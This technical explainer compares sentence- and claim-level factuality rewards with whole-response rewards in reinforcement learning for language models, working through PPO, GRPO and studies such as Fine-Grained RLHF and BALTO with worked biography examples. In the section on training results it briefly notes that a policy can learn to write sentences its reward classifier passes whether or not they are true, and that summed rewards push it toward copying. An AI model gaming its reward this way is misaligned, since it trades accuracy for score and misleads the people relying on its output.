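# Sentence- and claim-level factuality rewards compared with whole-response rewards in training language models

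## Reinforcement learning on long answers that are partly false

Factuality training teaches language models to make fewer false statements. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a checking procedure scores it, and a parameter update makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. The score can be a single number for the complete answer, called a *whole-response reward* (also "holistic" or "response-level"). It can also be a set of numbers for individual sentences, claims or words in the answer, called a *dense reward*.

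The choice matters because long answers are often neither wholly true nor wholly false. Take this short biography:

> Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. She died in France in 1934.

The only error in the Curie biography is the year of her chemistry prize, which she won in 1911. Real systems make the same kind of error. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that the search engine PerplexityAI dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. Any single score for the Curie biography has to cover both the wrong year and all the correct statements.

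### From a sampled answer to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. An answer sampled this way during training is a *rollout*. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in the terms of reinforcement learning, where each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

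A scoring procedure then reads the rollout and returns a reward. For factuality this is usually a *verifier*, a model or pipeline that judges whether claims have support in some body of evidence. The training algorithm converts the reward into an *advantage* $A_t$ for each token $y_t$ and moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

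The gradient term is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable given the preceding text. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction, a negative one moves it in the opposite direction, and the size of the advantage scales the update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from the aim of maximizing expected reward. It defines the advantage as how much higher the expected reward is after choosing this token than it is on average from the same point in the text.

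To keep the policy near its starting point, the algorithm also stores a frozen copy of the initial model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalizes each token by $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ is a small weight. Averaged over sampled tokens, the log ratio estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Wu and colleagues include the penalty to keep the text fluent, because without it the policy could drift toward badly written text that still earns a high reward.

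Algorithms differ mostly in how they get from reward to advantage. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) usually trains a second network for this, the *value model* (or critic), which looks at an unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come. With a whole-response reward, the final token receives the full score and every earlier token receives only its KL penalty. The value model fills the gap. At each step the algorithm computes $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the reward at that token plus the change in predicted future reward, and the advantage is a weighted sum of this $\delta$ and the later ones. If the value model has learned that wrong years cost reward, its prediction drops as soon as "1921" appears, and that token can get a negative advantage although the score arrives only at the end. That is the ideal case. Shen and colleagues note that sparse or binary rewards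 leave the value model with noisy targets, so its estimates can be badly off. The other part of PPO is a limit on step size, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the policy maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further, so a single batch of rollouts is less likely to move the policy far.

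*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) drops the value model, which, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. Suppose the policy writes eight Curie biographies, one has no error, and the reward is 1 for an error-free answer and 0 otherwise. The error-free biography gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If all eight contain an error, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group gives the policy no learning signal apart from the KL penalty. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its standard form adds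 the KL penalty to the training objective instead of to the token rewards.

### How to count what is true

The usual unit for scoring the truth of a long answer is the *atomic claim*, a statement from the answer that carries one piece of information and that a reader can check on its own. (Min and colleagues call it an "atomic fact", although many are false.) The Curie biography can reasonably be split into eight atomic claims: she moved to Paris; she moved there in 1891; she shared the physics prize; she shared it in 1903; she won the chemistry prize; she won it in 1921; she died in France; she died in 1934. Evidence supports seven of them, so the biography's *factual precision*, the share of its claims that evidence supports, is 7/8, or 87.5%.

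FActScore is this share, averaged over a model's answers. Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators split each text into atomic facts and check them against the English Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, InstructGPT (an earlier OpenAI model) 42.5% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts each, about 4.4 to a sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which is the argument for scoring claims rather than whole sentences. In the second sentence of the Curie biography, for example, three of the four claims are right, but marking the sentence false would count all four as wrong.

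Some of FActScore's scoring conventions matter when it is used for training. It weights all claims equally, so "she died in France" counts as much as the year of a Nobel Prize. The label percentages in the FActScore paper imply that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator and lower the score. The average excludes refusals. FActScore also doesn't measure recall, so a model that writes one safe sentence can score 100%, a weakness that Min and colleagues acknowledge.

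VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, changes both the unit and the formula. It extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction, and it reads each sentence with its neighbours so that "she" becomes "Marie Curie". It then sends each claim to Google Search as a query, and a language model judges the claim against up to ten results. The score combines precision $P$ with a recall term. For an answer with $S$ supported claims,

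$$R = \min(S/K,\, 1), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims that models produce on that kind of task.

VeriScore's claims are also larger than atomic claims. Each describes one event or state with its time and place, and counts as supported only if every part is supported. The Curie biography then has four claims instead of eight, and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" is unsupported as a whole. The same text's precision falls from 87.5% to 75%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used $K = 20$ for biographies, which gives this one a recall of 3/20 and an $F_1@K$ of 0.25. With $K = 3$, it scores 0.86. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets $K$ to the median number of *supported* claims, while Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims.

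An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and was inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore groups contradicted and inconclusive claims together, so a reward built on it penalizes true statements that a search happens not to confirm. Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's judgments in a human audit. On claims where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted and only 65% of those it rejected. They also ran the scorer twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them, so the number of claims used as the score's denominator is noisy too.

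Many applications give the model documents and ask for an answer based on them. Such answers are judged on *faithfulness*, which means agreement with the documents, whether or not the documents are true. If the supplied document gave 1921 for the chemistry prize, the Curie biography would be faithful on that point but wrong. Some tests deliberately use this difference. ConFiQA, one of the question sets used in *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), supplies counterfactual passages and rewards answers that follow the passage over the real fact. In this setting, *hallucination* means content that the documents contradict or do not support.

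### Few wrong words, many wrong answers

Li and colleagues ran a pilot study that shows why researchers began to study where to place rewards. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions whose answers must rest on numerical evidence. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of an answer on average, with a median of 1.87%. Yet when the model answered each question eight times, as it would in GRPO, 94.7% of these groups of eight contained at least one hallucinated answer.

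The second figure counts a group if even one of its eight answers is faulty, so it can be high even when most answers are free of errors. If every answer had an independent one-in-five chance of an error, 83% of groups would qualify. Two other figures from the same paper are more informative. Groups in which at least five of the eight answers were faulty accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations, and on the test set, before any of the new training, only 34.6% of the model's answers were free of hallucinated claims. A reward of 1 for a clean answer and 0 for any other would give about two-thirds of these answers a zero, often because of errors in only two or three tokens in a hundred. On the hardest questions, there would often be no clean answer to compare the others with.

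It is less clear how far this pattern extends. When a model writes financial answers from supplied documents, those documents contain most of the content it needs. ChatGPT wrote its 2023 biographies from memory, and more than 40% of their atomic facts were unsupported or irrelevant, so errors there were not sparse (claims and tokens are different units, but the gap is large). The share of tokens marked wrong also depends on how much text each mark covers. *BALTO* marks the smallest wrong span it can isolate, such as a single percentage, and marking whole claims would raise the share. Automatic detection also introduces errors. When Li and colleagues compared their evaluator with human annotators on 90 samples, it found 92.4% of the real hallucinations, but about one in five of the claims it flagged was not a hallucination.

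### Three choices inside "claim-level reward"

Papers use phrases like "claim-level reward" or "fine-grained reward" for quite different things, because building such a reward involves three separate decisions:

- the unit checked: what the verifier passes judgment on, whether an atomic claim, a sentence or the whole answer;
- the combination: how the separate verdicts become a reward, for example as a share, as a pass only if nothing fails, or with no merging at all;
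- the unit credited: which tokens the resulting number makes more or less probable.

FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, checks every claim but gives the whole answer a single reward. The main term of that reward is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. For the Curie biography, this term is 7/9, or 0.78, and it feeds into an advantage that every token shares, including "1921". Wu and colleagues' factuality model judges whole sentences instead of individual claims, but each sentence gets its own reward, which is assigned to its last token.

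The experiments in *BALTO* offer an unusually clean view of the difference, because Li and colleagues fed the verdicts of one evaluator into four training methods. GRPO-B and GRPO-D are their names for two versions of ordinary GRPO, and FSPO is an earlier method by Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng that they reimplemented. Applied to the Curie biography, with a document that gives the right dates, the four work like this:

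| Method | Combination of the claim verdicts | Score of the biography | Tokens credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-B | 1 if no claim fails, otherwise 0 | 0 | all, equally |
| GRPO-D | share of claims that pass | 0.875 | all, equally |
| FSPO | share of claims that pass | 0.875 | all, but the sign flips on claims whose verdict disagrees with the answer's advantage |
| BALTO | none | no overall score | "1921" down, tokens of supported claims up, the rest untouched |

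All the rows use claim-level checking. GRPO-D differs from GRPO-B only in how it combines the results, so that an answer with one false claim no longer scores the same as an answer full of them. BALTO differs from GRPO-B both in how it combines the results and in which tokens it credits together, so a gain over GRPO-B can't be attributed to one change or the other. Comparing BALTO with GRPO-D is closer but still imperfect, because BALTO computes advantages from each answer alone, without comparing it to the rest of the group. Unlike GRPO-D, it can therefore learn from a group in which all eight answers are equally bad.

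## Turning human error marks into sentence rewards

Rewarding individual sentences for being true goes back to Fine-Grained RLHF, a question-answering experiment that Wu and colleagues published in June 2023. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the policy trains on that model's single score. Wu and colleagues instead asked people to mark the errors inside an answer and turned those marks into rewards at the ends of sentences.

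Their policy was T5-large, a 2019 Google model with about 770 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the Qwen3-8B model in the *BALTO* pilot study. It often copied its source passages almost word for word, which a current model might not do. The gains below may therefore differ in size for newer models.

### Marking the errors

The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with more than one reasonable answer. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" is one of them, because Robert Borden left office that year and Arthur Meighen took over. Wu and colleagues gave the policy Wikipedia passages with each question and had it write a short answer from them. Facts were judged against these passages, so the experiment measured what this report calls faithfulness, although the paper calls it factuality. The resulting dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, has 3,853 training questions,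 500 for development and 948 for testing.

T5-large first learned the task by imitating 1,000 human-written answers. This supervised model then answered the remaining training questions, and 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whom the researchers had chosen through a qualification test, marked up one answer per question. They looked for three categories of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text;
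- facts that the passages contradict or do not mention;
- missing information, which is a property of the whole answer and not of any stretch of it.

The workers also rewrote each answer to fix the errors they had marked. They marked irrelevant text as irrelevant without checking whether it was true. Of the marked stretches, 76% fell into the first category and 24% into the second, so the 24% excludes false statements that were also irrelevant.

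Two workers independently marked the same 300 answers, and they seldom chose the same start and end for an error. For example, if an answer gives the wrong years for someone's term of office, one careful reader will mark the years and another will mark the whole clause. The workers agreed much better on coarser questions. They agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences. For relevance, they agreed on 83% of "sub-sentences", the pieces between commas or semicolons, and for completeness they agreed on 85% of answers. Wu and colleagues therefore assigned factuality rewards to sentences, relevance rewards to sub-sentences and completeness rewards to whole answers.

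The sentence became the unit for judging facts because annotators could agree on it, but nobody had tested whether it was the best unit for the policy to learn from. One drawback is that a single wrong year makes the whole sentence count as false, as in the second sentence of the Curie biography.

### From marks to numbers

People can't mark every rollout during training, so Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on the human marks. All three use Longformer-base, a language model designed for long inputs and used here to output scores instead of text. The factuality model's input is the question, the passages and the complete answer, with a separator token before each sentence. At each separator, the model classifies the next sentence as "has error" or "no error", giving a reward of −1 or +1, respectively. The relevance model works the same way on sub-sentences, but its input leaves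 out the passages. The completeness model gives the whole answer one continuous score.

The reward models run only after the policy has finished its answer. The rewards are dense because of where they go: each one belongs to the last token of the segment it concerns. For token $y_t$, the combined reward is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

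Here $k$ is the error category, $L_k$ is the number of segments that category divides the answer into, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token of segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so most tokens get only the KL penalty. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Wu and colleagues fixed the weight for facts, searched over the other two, and chose values at which all three rewards rose during training. PPO then uses its value model to compute advantages from these token rewards as usual.

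The supervised model's answer to the Canadian question shows the arithmetic. It had two sentences, one stating that Borden was prime minister from 1911 to 1920 and the other that Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1926. The second is wrong: Meighen lost the election of 1921 and returned for only a few months in 1926. If the classifiers make no mistakes, the last token of the Borden sentence gets 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for relevance, a total of 0.8. The last token of the Meighen sentence gets −0.5 and 0.3, or −0.2, plus 0.3 times the completeness score, because it also ends the answer. After training, the policy gave Meighen's two terms separately and correctly. (So did the policy trained on preferences, which makes this a good illustration of the method but no evidence for it.)

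The rewards in this formula add up over the answer, whereas factual precision is the share of statements that are correct. Each true and relevant sentence adds at least 0.8, so the policy can increase its total reward by writing more of them. Switching from a whole-response share to this kind of sentence reward therefore changes what the policy is trained to maximize, as well as where in the answer it receives the reward.

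### The price and quality of the labels

For comparison, the same workers also judged four answers to each question in pairs, choosing the better answer in each of the six pairs or calling a tie. Wu and colleagues trained a fourth Longformer on these choices and used its score as the whole-response reward.

Either kind of labelling took about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65. The ASQA paper reports that writing a reference answer takes about 15 minutes. The equal price favours error marks, since one might expect detailed feedback to cost more. But in that time a worker either marked and corrected one answer or made six comparisons. After dropping ties, Wu and colleagues had 14,981 pairs for the preference model. They had 5,011 labelled sentences for the factuality model, of which 1,600 contained an error. In both tasks, workers could also see a human-written answer, which probably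 helped them. Wu and colleagues included it so that everyone would interpret the ambiguous questions in the same way, and they say the method does not need it.

On the development questions, the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while the preference model picked the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs. These accuracies aren't directly comparable because the tasks have different baselines. The preference model chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The factuality model judges whether a single sentence contains an error. In its training data, 68% of sentences had none, so always answering "no error" would be right about 68% of the time on such data. Measured against these baselines, the factuality model is about 10 points better and the preference model about 7.

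The factuality model's F1 score of 67.5 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) gives a better idea of what the policy was trained on. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the sentences it flagged would contain no factual error, and it would miss about a third of the false ones. In a sample of 20 of the model's mistakes, the sentences often rephrased the passages heavily. Most of the factual errors that workers marked were in the part of the answer that directly addressed the question, and the model caught more than 80% of those.

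The completeness model is somewhat fairer to compare with the preference model, because it also chooses between pairs of answers and trains with the same loss. It reached 70.9% accuracy. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that judging one defined kind of error is less subjective than judging overall quality, and they report that workers agreed more on each error category than on preferences. They may well be right, but they constructed the completeness pairs by rule instead of asking people to compare answers. They matched each answer to sentences in the passages and compared those with the sentences behind the corrected answer. Such a rule is more consistent than human preferences, so its choices are easier to predict.

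### What training changed

The automatic results on the test questions are averages over three training runs. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the corresponding reward model classifies as error-free. Completeness is the third reward model's average score, and ROUGE measures word overlap with the human-written answers.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
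|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Supervised, all 3,853 answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The share of sentences that the factuality model flags falls from 25.1% after supervised training to 21.9% with the preference reward and 18.4% with fine-grained rewards. The preference reward therefore achieved almost half of the reduction seen with fine-grained rewards, even though it gives a single score and its reward model was not much better than chance.

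These factuality scores favour the fine-grained policy, because they come from the same model that rewarded it during training. A policy trained this way can learn to write sentences that the classifier passes, whether or not they are true. The preference-trained policy was not trained on the classifier's scores. As an independent check, the same group of workers marked errors in all four policies' answers to 200 test questions, and the fine-grained policy had the lowest rate of factual errors. The preference reward also greatly reduced factual errors compared with the smaller supervised model. However, the preference-trained policy produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than the supervised model it started from, while the fine-grained policy produced less.

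Workers also compared the two policies' answers in pairs on 200 questions. They judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete than the preference-trained policy's on 39 questions (19.5%) and less complete on 19 (9.5%), with ties on the other 71%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues were surprised that fine-grained training also beat the supervised model trained on all the human-written answers, even though those answers take more than twice as long to produce as the marks. The reason may have little to do with reinforcement learning. According to the instructions given to workers, the people who wrote the reference answers may have used different passages. A model that imitates those answers may learn to include facts that its own passages do not contain, which count as errors in this experiment even when they are true.

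### Facts against relevance and completeness

The researchers retrained the policy with one reward removed at a time to see what each contributed. On the development questions, the policy trained with all three rewards had a factuality score of 0.825. Training with only the relevance and completeness rewards lowered the score to 0.640, from 0.735 for the supervised model before reinforcement learning.

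One of the paper's examples shows how this happened. The question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The passages put the total cost of the disaster, including compensation, towing and scrapping, at about $2 billion, but don't give a figure for raising the ship. The policy trained without the factuality reward answered that raising it cost about $2 billion, which is direct and relevant but uses the figure for the whole disaster. The policy trained with all three rewards gave two sentences of background and then correctly gave $2 billion as the total cost, but it never answered the question as asked.

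When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the policy failed in the opposite way. It copied large parts of the passages, so answers became 76% longer on average, the completeness score rose from 0.266 to 0.742, and the relevance score fell from 0.516 to 0.249. A reward summed over sentences encourages this copying unless another reward counteracts it, because copied sentences are nearly always faithful and each one earns another half point.

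Even small changes to the relevance weight had a large effect on the factuality score. With the other weights fixed, the test results were:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.2 raises factuality by 0.044, more than the 0.035 gap between fine-grained rewards and the preference reward. Increasing it to 0.4 lowers factuality to 0.760, below the preference-trained policy. The fine-grained method's lead on this score therefore depends on a setting that mostly controls how much the policy copies. Longer answers were more faithful here because the extra text came straight from the passages, whereas in open-ended biographies a model can keep its precision high by writing less.

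### Too many changes at once

In the question-answering experiment, the complete package worked better than the preference baseline for this model. Arguments that dense rewards work better than whole-response rewards often start from this result, but the package changed at least three things at once. The rewards moved from the end of the answer to the ends of segments. Three separate scores, with weights the researchers could tune, replaced one general score. And the human labels changed from "this answer is better" to "this sentence contains an error", which is a much more direct label if the goal is fewer errors.

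The paper has no question-answering run that kept the factuality classifier and its labels but averaged the verdicts over the sentences and gave the result as a reward at the last token. Such a run would have separated the effect of the first change from the effects of the other two. The removal tests can't do this, because removing the factuality model removes both the information about facts and its placement. Wu and colleagues did compare placements with a single scorer in a separate experiment, but it was on toxic language rather than factual error. They say the advantage over preferences is "potentially due to more specific and localized training signals", which combines two possible causes.

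### Sentence scores from ordinary preferences

Marking errors by hand is slow, but large collections of preference pairs already exist. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get sentence scores from those pairs without sentence labels.

Their reward model produces a running score $r$ at the end of each sentence. The score at that point reflects all the text so far, so the reward for sentence $c_i$ is the change that it causes:

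$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the running score is 0.5 for the prompt alone and 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9 after the first, second and third sentences of the Curie biography. The sentence rewards are the changes in this score: 0.5, −0.6 and 0.5. Their weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i \hat r(c_i)$, is the score for the whole answer. Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones.

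This method needs unequal weights. If every sentence had the same weight, the intermediate scores would cancel, and the sum would depend only on the final score and the prompt's score (in the example, 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9 − 0.5). The prompt's score is the same for both answers in a pair, so the model would be an ordinary whole-response reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning the weights with an attention mechanism, which gives a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is closer in meaning to the complete answer.

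An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with preference labels, averaged 80.72% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A whole-response model with the same data and settings averaged 78.00%, and a token-level model averaged 76.37%. Most of the gain over the whole-response model came from reasoning problems, where the score rose from 81.83% to 88.89%. On safety the two were almost level, at 77.24% and 77.03%.

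Qiu and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter policy with the sentence rewards and compared it with policies trained in other ways. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge pairs of answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, so the second column shows results adjusted for length.

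| Opponent of the sentence-reward policy | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Whole-response reward model, one score per answer | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Whole-response reward model, applied to each sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence-level reward model, one score per answer | 55.8% | 53.4% |

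The last row is close to the control missing from the 2023 experiment. Both policies used the same reward model and received the same total reward, differing only in whether it was split into weighted rewards at sentence ends or given as one number. Placing the rewards at sentence ends won 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after adjusting for length. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 52.5% and lost 46.7%. These results suggest a small benefit from placement alone, but the researchers used one random seed throughout, so a second training run might have come out differently. Adjusting for length nearly eliminates the method's advantage over the ordinary whole-response reward.

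The fourth row shows that dense rewards do not always help. Qiu and colleagues gave every sentence its own reward by scoring unfinished answers with a reward model trained only on complete ones. The resulting policy lost to the sentence-reward policy almost as often as the untrained starting model did, and far more often than the policy that received the same reward model's score once at the end. Its rewards were just as dense as the sentence-reward policy's, but because the reward model had not been trained on partial answers, its scores for them were too unreliable to help.

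None of these tests measured factuality. RewardBench covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and AlpacaEval records which answer the judge prefers without checking claims against evidence. Accuracy comes up only in two hand-picked examples at the end of the paper, and they are not convincing. In one, about unusual Christmas traditions, the token-level policy writes that adults in England fill their own stockings, which is marked as wrong. The sentence-reward policy's answer makes the same claim, unmarked, and the caption calls that answer the most reliable of the three.

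## How one score or many scores change the probability of each token

Whether the reward is one number or four, it affects the policy only through the advantage of each token. A four-sentence answer is enough to show the difference. Splitting the second sentence of the Curie biography gives one:

> Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. She died in France in 1934.

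Only the third sentence is false. Let $g_j$ be the sum of the gradient terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the tokens of sentence $j$, the direction that makes that sentence more probable. Leaving out clipping and length normalization, one advantage for the whole answer gives the update

$$A\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4),$$

while a separate advantage for each sentence gives

$$A_1 g_1 + A_2 g_2 + A_3 g_3 + A_4 g_4.$$

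### One advantage for four sentences

Suppose the reward is the share of true sentences, so the biography gets 0.75. Under GRPO, its advantage depends on the other rollouts in the group:

| Rewards of the other three biographies | Advantage of every token in this one |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −1.73 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | +1.41 |

When the other biographies are flawless, the update makes all four sentences less likely, including the three true ones. It makes all four more likely, including the one with the wrong year, when the others are worse. With group rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, this biography's reward of 0.75 equals the average, so its advantage is 0 and the update does not correct its error.

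In *BALTO*, Li and colleagues write the whole-response update as a sum over hallucinated tokens and faithful ones, both multiplied by the same negative advantage. They argue that because few tokens are hallucinated, the unwanted terms that lower the probability of faithful tokens can make up most of the update.

That is a fair description of one rollout, but much of the unwanted push cancels over many. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so

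$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Any part of the reward that does not depend on which token the policy picks at a given position adds nothing to the average update for that token. Shen and colleagues use this identity to show that rewards from earlier in the text do not affect the average update. The same is true of rewards for later sentences whose truth is unrelated to the current one.

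For example, suppose each sentence is true 75% of the time, independently of the others, and the advantage is the reward minus its long-run average of 0.75. When the chemistry sentence is false, the average advantage is −0.19, so training makes that sentence less probable on average. But in 42% of those answers the other three sentences are all true, so the reward is 0.75, the advantage is zero, and the false sentence isn't penalized. A true sentence gets a negative advantage about 16% of the time because of errors in other sentences. The whole-response reward therefore changes the probability of each sentence in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise.

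### Four rewards and a value model

Suppose each true sentence earns +1 and each false one −1, and a value model predicts the reward still to come. If three-quarters of sentences are true, the average reward per sentence is 0.5. Before the first sentence of a four-sentence response, the value model should predict 2, and its prediction should fall by 0.5 with each sentence written.

The weighted sum that PPO usually uses to compute advantages is called generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. Treating each sentence as one step and leaving rewards undiscounted, the formula is

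$$A_j = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{j+l},$$

where $\delta_j$ is, as before, the reward for sentence $j$ plus the change in predicted future reward. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much a sentence is credited with what happens after it. At 0, each sentence gets only its own $\delta$. At 1, it gets all the rewards from that point on, minus the value model's prediction.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (false) | Sentence 4 |
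|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Prediction before the sentence | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.44 | −0.13 | −1.25 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The false sentence gets the lowest advantage at every setting. With $\lambda = 0$, every true sentence becomes more probable. With $\lambda = 1$, the physics sentence becomes less probable although it is true, because an error follows it.

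GRPO can also use sentence rewards, even though it has no value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning, includes a version that scores every reasoning step. It normalizes the step rewards within the group and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward. The group with shares of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 contains 12 true sentences and four false ones, so the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The group average replaces the value model, and the four sentences of this biography get advantages of 0, −0.58, −1.15 and 0.58. These are the $\lambda = 1$ advantages from the table divided by 0.87.

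### The same total, paid at the end

The sentence rewards add up to 2. A trainer could instead give nothing until the last sentence and then pay the full 2. With a perfect value model, the advantages would be exactly the same:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (false) | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Perfect prediction before the sentence | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
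| Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The difference comes from what the value model has to predict. With sentence rewards, it can predict perfectly here just by counting the sentences left. With one final reward, its prediction must also include the points for earlier sentences, which are not awarded until the end. The prediction has to rise after each true sentence and drop from 3 to 1.5 after "1921", so the value model must detect the error itself. A value model that only counted sentences would predict 2 throughout, which would make every advantage 0, as under GRPO.

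Detecting the error may be harder for the value model than for the verifier. A verifier can look up Curie's prizes, while a value model usually reads only the prompt and the answer so far. Both have the evidence if the prompt includes source documents, but when the policy is writing from memory, the value model has to rely on its own parameters. Dense rewards therefore reduce the value model's work most where errors are hard to recognize without looking anything up.

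The value model matters even more when the calculation runs over tokens, because $\lambda$ then shrinks credit at every token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token of a 100-token answer receives the final score with a weight of $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.6%, so nearly all of its credit must come through changes in the value model's predictions. If the first sentence has 25 tokens and its reward arrives at its last token, the first token receives that reward with a weight of 29%.

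Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, describe credit assignment as dividing a fixed budget. With exact predictions and $\lambda = 0$, the advantages in an answer always add up to its total reward minus the prediction at the start. In their account, GRPO spreads this budget evenly over the tokens. The Curie biography's budget is 2 − 2 = 0, so an even spread would give every token an advantage of 0 and hide the three advantages of 0.5 and the one of −1.5.

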